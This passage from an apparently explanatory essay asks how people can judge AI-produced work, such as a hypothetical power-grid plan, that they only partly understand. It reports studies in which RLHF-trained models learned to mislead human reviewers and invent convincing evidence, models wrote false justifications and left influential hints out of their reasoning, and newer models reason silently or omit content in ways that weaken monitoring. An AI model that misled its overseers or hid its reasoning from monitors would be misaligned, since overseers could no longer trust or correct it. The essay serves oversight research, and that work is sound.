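Suppose that ten plans would each prevent 20% of blackouts. The company's simulator is right on average, but its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 28% on average, and with 50 such plans it will be about 31%. A company that picks the plan with the highest estimate will expect 28% or 31% but get 20%, because the simulator probably overestimated that plan.

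The plan with the highest estimate is still the best one to choose if some of the plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move it further when the estimates are less precise. The company can do this for random errors if it knows roughly how large they are. It cannot easily do this for a system that searches for the simulator's mistakes, because it does not know how large the mistakes are where the system has looked.

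### Training for approval

In the calculation with 50 candidates, each bad plan has a 10% chance of passing the check by luck. Training can raise that chance. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. Like the search through 50 candidates, this process favors outputs that pass a human check, whether or not they are good.

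Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of RLHF on small models that are now long out of date. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each task, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

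The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after this training. The readers had 3 minutes for each answer, and the students had 10 minutes for each program. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and participants earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
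|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after the models were trained, although the share of correct ones barely rose. The reviewers had not become careless, since students spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers usually look for. One incorrect program passed every test its reviewer had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet it was easier to recognize as wrong. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics.

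These results come from two tasks and from reviewers under time pressure, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to engineers who spend weeks on a grid plan. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* also notes that training on human ratings reinforces a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was that the reward did not always match the truth. Developers can fix this where they have an answer key, but there is none for a plan that experts cannot fully verify.

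But the company can withhold part of its check. If the AI system can use the simulator while it works on the plan, the engineers can reserve a second simulator, built on different assumptions, and a set of recorded faults that the system has never seen. The misleading programs passed the reviewers' own tests but failed the larger set, which was little used in training. A plan that does well in the first simulator and badly in the second is probably exploiting flaws in the first.

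## How well do people judge work they only partly understand?

No matter how many simulators the grid company uses, its engineers will still have to read and judge the plan. Experiments can measure how well people do this kind of work, because the researchers know which outputs are correct and can count the reviewers' mistakes.

### Following an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an AI agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

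In the first study, participants gave the agent everyday tasks and could read a running record of its steps. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Six participants received such an estimate, but only three noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. Participants also sometimes had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

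The second study compared three types of summary of an agent's finished tasks. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% of the time with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between types of summary, which may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible.

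In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each requirement to the screenshots that supported it. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors.

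When the engineers accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 3.6 with the original display to 4.8 with the new one. When they accepted a right answer, it was 5.0 with the original display and 4.7 with the new one. A manager could have used the engineers' confidence to decide which approvals to recheck with the original display, but not with the new one, where confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. The sample is very small, and the true rise in confidence for wrong answers could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The rise may have occurred because the new display put a green check mark beside every requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even when the record was wrong.

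### Excerpts or explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of help makes AI errors easier to catch. They asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

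| | Full article | Three excerpts | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the others if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The groups were about equally confident, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But people who read the explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy looks respectable only because most of the answers were right. If half had been wrong, the same error rates would have given them about 69% accuracy, compared with 82% for each of the other groups.

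The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of explanations. The researchers asked the explaining model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to mistake a justification for an independent check. The grid engineers could make a similar mistake if they asked an AI system why step 12 was right and took the reply as evidence that it was.

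### When does an explanation help?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI system's explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

The results of Irons and colleagues fit this thesis, because an excerpt gives readers something to compare with the answer, while an explanation mostly gives them reasons to accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of related experiments, similarly concludes that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

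But making an answer easier to verify is not always enough. The display in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study put the evidence one click away but did not reduce the number of wrong answers participants accepted. Many checked the parts where mistakes would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Warnings that AI systems make mistakes are meant to produce doubt, but they had weak and mixed effects in the experiments Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better. The company could give its engineers a list of the conditions in which the system's earlier plans went wrong.

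Sometimes people cannot verify an answer at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high school graduates an AI model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Adding an argument for the answer raised accuracy to 58%, but people accepted more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones. With arguments both for and against the answer, accuracy was 60%, and the share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 53% to 47%. People who read the model's full written reasoning were also 60% accurate, but they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers.

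Fok and Weld argue that no explanation should help people who cannot verify the answer, so the result for two-sided explanations counts against their view. They could reply that an objection points the reader to a particular step, and that someone with a school education can check one step without being able to solve the whole problem. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Still, it would take the company little effort to ask for the best case against each of the 4 unexplained steps, along with a measurement or simulation that could settle whether the objection is right.

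### One adviser or two

Researchers have studied two-sided argument for longer in experiments on debate. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the advisers could read a text that the judges could not see. Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes in human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI advisers of varying ability. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

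Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks. When the advisers had no hidden text to draw on, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer on their own.

Later experiments also record what judges believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who started with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, so the adviser talked some of them out of correct beliefs.

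In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a short debate, judges picked the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% but not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Consultancy brought no improvement. Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

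Human judges who were very confident after a debate were more likely to be right, so confidence can be informative, depending on how people arrived at it. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may have been due to chance.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces its readers and *faithful* if it correctly describes what led the AI system to its output. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers, as Exame reports. Other researchers have since objected that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the steps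 never mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the original test counted as faithful under other measures. The original figures may therefore overstate how unfaithful the explanations were.

The engineers can test what a relay delay does without a faithful explanation. But a plausible, unfaithful explanation could mislead them about whether the system was trying to prevent blackouts or only to score well in the simulator.

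People often miss flaws in written reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that users' trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, which fits Ought's finding that judges overlooked missing evidence. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts repetitive and hard to follow, and turned to outside checks such as web searches.

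Written reasoning may also mislead AI reviewers. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of another OpenAI model's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many records the comparison included. In other tests, such reasoning helped reviewers find problems that the actions alone did not reveal. The company should therefore not assume that giving a reviewer the system's reasoning will improve the review.

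### Reasoning that is never written down

Even an honest written account may omit much of what mattered, because AI models are getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that many properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

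Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

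Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Better models may therefore write down less of their reasoning, even if nobody intends this. Design changes can have the same effect. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models so that they can think longer before writing each piece of reasoning.

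This makes it harder for the grid company to study the reasoning behind the plan. Even a complete copy of the system's written reasoning might not include the reason for a particular step.

### Rejecting correct work

Reviewers also reject correct work. In Ought's experiment they rejected most of the true claims, and in Irons's study the people who saw excerpts rejected about one right answer in six. On the grid, rejecting a correct step would allow blackouts that the step could have prevented.

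Specialists can misjudge work too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them. Several of its answers were first marked wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the experts' own solutions. Two other problems did not fully specify a convention, so more than one numerical answer was acceptable.

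For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers to six sets of physics problems that researchers use to test AI models. Of the errors they audited, 63% were in the test materials. In many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong.

As AI systems improve, a larger share of reviewers' objections will be mistaken, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Suppose 990 of 1,000 proposed steps are sound, and reviewers reject 5% of the sound steps and 80% of the faulty ones. They will reject about 50 sound steps and 8 faulty ones, so about six in seven rejections will be mistaken. The reviewers are still useful, because they reduce the number of faulty steps from 10 to 2, but someone should re-examine each rejected step before discarding it.

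Physicists can settle such a disagreement by repeating the calculation. The company may never find out that it wrongly rejected a step, because it never uses that step. It is more likely to find out about a step it wrongly accepted, since that step may cause a blackout. If it learns only from the failures it sees, its reviewers will probably become too strict.

### Keeping the skills that reviewers need

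Reviewers can judge a plan only if they understand the subject, and relying on AI may prevent them from learning it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know, some with the help of an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to review an AI system's work. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain concepts tended to do better than those who had it write the code.

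This was one short session with an unfamiliar tool, so it does not show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this also happens. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The grid company could address both problems by having engineers propose their own settings for a few steps before they see the system's.

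### From short tasks to a 40-step plan

Most participants in these experiments worked alone, for minutes at a time, on subjects outside their expertise. The grid engineers have weeks, can run tests and can divide the work according to what each knows, so they may catch many errors that the participants missed.

Other differences make the engineers' task harder than the participants'. In the experiments, usually 30% to 50% of the answers were wrong, so attentive participants often came across errors. An engineer who approves one sound step after another may stop looking carefully. Most experimental tasks also involved judging a single answer, whereas the worst fault in a grid plan may lie in how several steps interact. The researchers also gave participants whatever material they needed, which people checking an AI's work may not have. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous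 Research Agents*, found that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

The company therefore cannot use the accuracy figures to predict how many faults its engineers will miss. Comparisons between kinds of help are more useful, particularly where several experiments had similar results. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers in two different tasks, and Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when training made a model's arguments more persuasive. Engineers are probably susceptible too, although expertise might make the effect smaller.

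The company can measure its own reviewers more directly. It could plant known faults in copies of the plan, such as two relay delays that would disconnect neighboring lines at once, and mix these with unaltered copies without telling reviewers which are which. It could then measure how many faults they catch, how many sound steps they reject and whether they are more confident when they are right. The results would replace the guesses about error rates in the calculations above. But the company can plant only faults that somebody there has thought of. A team that found 18 of 20 planted faults would have good evidence that it can catch familiar mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a fault in the 4 steps that nobody can explain.

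## How should partial understanding be expressed as a probability?

A test with planted faults can show the company how often its engineers misjudge a single step. But the company has to decide about the whole plan, and small doubts about each of 40 steps can add up to a large doubt about the plan.

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good reason to believe every statement in a new book. But readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains a mistake and says so in the preface. Each belief seems rational, yet they cannot all be true.

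Makinson tentatively answered that each belief may be rational on its own even though the set of them is not. He conceded the perhaps unwelcome implication that the author would have to change some of these beliefs to have a rational set. In a 2012 article, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. There he treated conjunction, the step from believing each of several claims to believing them all, as a "lossy" rule.

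Credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, make the loss easy to see. Suppose the book makes 300 claims and the author has a credence of 0.99 in each. If mistakes in different claims are independent, the chance that the book contains none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore be nearly certain of each claim and still be about 95% sure that at least one is wrong. The grid engineers are in a similar position when they approve 30 steps one at a time.

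### Adding up the doubts

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how doubts about the premises of a valid argument carry over to its conclusion. (An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true.) The *uncertainty* of a statement, U, is the probability that it is false. Adams's basic result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Patrick Suppes, is that a conclusion is no more uncertain than its premises added together:

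U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n).

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is never more than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, however the premises are related.

Suppose the grid plan works if and only if every step works. The engineers give each of the 30 checked steps a 0.99 chance of working with the others in place, and each of the 6 simulated steps a 0.95 chance. If failures of different steps are independent, the engineers can multiply these chances to get the plan's chance of working. If they know nothing about how the failures are related, they can only calculate the lowest and highest values that chance could have.

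| Steps | Chance that each works | Chance that all work, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 checked | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 6 simulated | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| All 36 | | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The lowest value for all 36 steps comes from applying Adams's result by adding up the doubts, which gives 30 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.60. It applies if no two steps ever fail together. The highest value applies if failures coincide as much as possible, so that all 6 simulated steps fail on the same occasions and the checked steps fail only on some of those occasions.

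If the engineers give each of the 4 unexplained steps a 0.5 chance of working, the probability for the whole plan, assuming the steps succeed or fail independently, falls from 0.54 to about 0.03. If they give each a 0.95 chance, it falls only to 0.44. These are the chances that the plan works as designed. A figure of 0.03 does not mean that a blackout is 97% likely, because a step might fail by having no useful effect.

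Safety engineers use the same two calculations, multiplying the probabilities or adding up the doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both to part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The case concerned whether an AI model would help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but each needed a probability of 99.3% for the conclusion to reach 95%. By the same arithmetic, each of the 40 grid steps would need almost 99.9%. (Barrett and colleagues say that adding up the doubts assumes the claims are independent, but Adams's result shows that it does not.)

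The requirement is less strict if the plan can still succeed when some steps fail. Suppose two of the simulated steps protect the same line and either is enough, so they endanger the plan only if both fail. Together they add at most 0.05 to the total doubt, instead of 0.10, and only 0.0025 if their failures are independent. Adams proved a refined version of his result that gives less weight to premises that can substitute for one another.

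### Does multiplying many stages understate success?

Yudkowsky argues that people should not estimate an event's probability by listing the stages it requires and multiplying their probabilities, because this "multiple-stage fallacy" can make almost anything look unlikely. His main example, as the forum entry *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, while Silver's figures for the two remaining stages implied only 25%.

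Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

- People use the probability that a stage seemed to have at the start, instead of its probability given that every earlier stage succeeded.
- They overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a longer list of stages produces a smaller answer.

The engineers could easily make the first mistake with the 4 unexplained steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the AI system understands this grid well, in which case all 4 steps work. Otherwise, each step independently has a 50% chance of working. Each step then has a 90% chance overall, and multiplying these four probabilities gives 66%. But the true chance that all 4 work is 81%. Three successes would be strong evidence that the system understands the grid, raising the probability that the fourth step works from 90% to over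 98%.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid, because the probability that several things all happen always equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) defends the method on these grounds. Yudkowsky had criticized jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, had found only one plausible route, and had wanted the answer to be higher. He conceded that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after several surprising successes, but pointed out that businesses often use this method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that they do fairly well.

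Those businesses can count how many people drop out at each stage, whereas Silver had to guess. The grid plan has both kinds of estimate. The company can plant faults to get some data on how reliable its engineers' checks are, but a figure of 0.5 for an unexplained step may mean only that nobody knows. If the engineers described one such step as two changes, a delay and a reset time, and gave each a 0.5 chance, the chance for that step would fall to 0.25 even though nobody had learned anything.

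The low figure of 0.03 for the whole plan is therefore open to Yudkowsky's objection. If the 4 steps either all work or all fail, a 0.5 chance for each gives about 0.27 for the whole plan. But the objection does not apply when the steps are all necessary and their failures have separate causes. People can then make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all, which *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) describes.

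### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the engineers have assumed that their own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the risk of a disaster, the result is only the probability of the disaster *if the expert's argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The full probability is

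P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a study concludes that the grid plan has a 1 in a million chance of causing a region-wide collapse. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that the study's argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. More than 90% of this comes from the possibility that the study is wrong. A more detailed study that put the risk at 1 in a billion, but was just as likely to be wrong, would lower the total only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a mistake would lower it to about 6 in a million. Past a certain point, the company gains more by checking the argument than by refining the number it produces.

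Ord and colleagues suggest looking for mistakes separately in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. For the grid, the theory is the physics of electricity, which is very unlikely to be wrong. The model describes these particular relays, lines and customers, and could easily leave something out. The calculations could contain a simple slip, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program gave results in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

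Assuming a 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate leaves out the many flawed papers that are never retracted, although it includes some retracted for misconduct rather than error.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistaken study can overstate a risk as well as understate it. But when a study puts a risk at 1 in a million, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubt about the study usually raises the estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate close to certainty.

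After Ord applied the argument at a conference to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a CERN physicist raised a different objection. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," the physicist said, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that the analysis was meant for experiments that could threaten humanity's existence, not for ones whose results people can correct later.

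The physicist was right that the formula applies to everything, but it does not make everything look dangerous. If a study puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of a mistake hardly changes the estimate. The risk given a mistake, P(X | not A), should be roughly what people would have estimated without the study. For example, people would think a toaster very unlikely to threaten humanity even without a safety report, so a flaw in the report should not change that. The grid company could base this figure on how often similar changes to other grids have caused a collapse.

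### Correlated errors

A second argument can also reduce the risk from a flaw in the first. Suppose another study puts the risk of collapse at 1 in a million too, and has the same 1% chance of being wrong. If the studies' flaws are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But if both rely on the same model of the grid and are always wrong together, the total risk stays at 11 in a million. Errors that tend to occur together because they share a cause are called *correlated errors*.

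*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI systems produce most of the evidence about whether the next generation of AI is safe. In one example, an AI system writes ten papers, each providing some evidence that its successor is not covertly pursuing goals of its own. If people treat the papers as independent, the successor looks very safe. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, the successor could be much more dangerous than it looks, even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct.

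Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the grid company starts with a credence of 0.5 that the plan is safe and commissions ten studies. Each study has a 90% chance of favoring the plan if it is safe and a 30% chance if it is unsafe. If all ten favor the plan and the studies are independent, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that all ten use the same relay data, and that there is a 5% chance that an error in the data makes every study favor the plan whether or not it is safe. The chance that the plan is unsafe is then about 12%. If a hundred more studies using the same data also favored the plan, that chance would rise back to about 50%, because even a safe plan should get an unfavorable result from about one study in ten, so 110 favorable results in a row would almost certainly come from an error in the data.

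Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such correlations:

- The AI systems that do the research share weights, training data and training methods.
- The human reviewers share biases.
- The studies share assumptions and methods.

AI systems can also produce far more studies than people can, which makes the connections harder to trace. Comparing the studies two at a time is not enough, because a group of results can depend on one another even if no two of them do. People could avoid the problem by relying on a few key studies, but if an AI system chose them, people would have to trust its choice.

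Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain of necessary steps. If the 6 simulated steps all depend on whether one simulator is accurate, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all 6 work will be closer to 0.95 than to 0.74. The company therefore needs to know whether the plan requires all of the correlated items or only one of them before it can tell whether correlation helps or hurts. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) describes a method for safety cases that combines claims in different ways depending on how independent and diverse they are.

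### What agreement between AI systems shows

The company could also ask other AI systems about the unexplained steps, as Ross suggested for opaque models in general. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether one model's reaction to another's answer can reveal mistakes. They had a second model read the first model's answer and measured the probability it assigned to the words. They wanted a signal that would work when a model is confidently wrong, because its own uncertainty is then too low to give a warning.

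When a second model scored the first model's answers on a broad multiple-choice exam, it assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time. The second model did not have to be more capable than the first, as long as it came from a different family. But the method stopped working when both models had the same gaps in their knowledge. It did worse than chance on trivia questions for one pair of about equal ability. The models were small and are now outdated, but the limitation applies to any pair that makes the same mistakes.

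Other studies suggest that shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

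*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Asking one system the same question repeatedly is not much better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed questions that students had put to GPT-4.1, an older model, 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a difficult science question agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

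If another AI system rates one of the 4 unexplained delays as very surprising, the engineers should look at that delay again, although the rating may only mean that the system would have chosen a different setting that also works. If five systems all approve the delay, the engineers should not multiply the systems' chances of error together as if they were five independent experts.

### One number, a range or two scales

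Once the engineers have combined their doubts, they have to tell the directors the result. A single credence is easiest to use because the company can compare it with the probability that would justify action, and check over many decisions whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

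However, a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen about 500 heads will give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin may give the same figure because they don't know which side the bend favors. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, the first person will hardly change their estimate, while the second will raise theirs a lot. The company could therefore report both its credence and how much a given result would change it.

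Supporters of *imprecise probability* would give a range for the bent coin instead. Ranges for the steps also give a range for the whole plan. If the steps are independent, and each checked step has a 0.985 to 0.995 chance of working and each simulated step a 0.90 to 0.98 chance, then the chance that all 36 work is between 0.34 and 0.76. If the engineers know nothing about how failures are related, the range widens to between 0 and 0.98. That range reflects what they know but is almost useless, so they would do better to find out which failures share a cause than to argue about the second decimal place of each step's probability.

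The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that probability ranges can lead people to turn down a guaranteed gain. In his example, a person is offered two bets on the same claim. One loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the other wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose range for the claim runs from 10% to 80% might refuse both, because each would lose money on average at some probabilities in that range. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together.

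A more practical problem is that a range can be too wide for evidence to narrow. Suppose the engineers allow the probability that an unexplained step works to be anything between 0 and 1. However many favorable simulations they run, some starting probability in that range is low enough to outweigh them, so the range stays the same. The engineers have to rule out some extreme values before simulations can narrow it.

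The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how much evidence there is, how good it is and how well it agrees, rather than a probability.

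The grid company's calculation gives the same figure, 0.74, for the 30 checked steps and for the 6 simulated ones, even though engineers examined each checked step separately and all 6 simulated steps depend on one program. Rating likelihood and confidence on separate scales would help the company by showing this difference in evidence.

The words on such scales can still mislead. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that people reading IPCC statements took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so the company should print the numbers next to the words. The IPCC's scales also don't include a rule for turning a likelihood and a confidence level into a decision. The directors would still have to judge how cautious to be when confidence is low.

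Some safety engineers avoid probabilities and count doubts instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many of the doubts raised have been resolved. The company might report 30 out of 40. This shows progress, but it counts a doubt about when a battery charges the same as a doubt about whether a hospital will lose power, and it leaves out doubts that nobody has raised.

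### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that unraised doubts are a serious problem for science. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every alternative they have considered. This is reliable only if they have considered the alternatives that are likely to be true, and Stanford argued from the history of science that they often have not. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body carried its traits to its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

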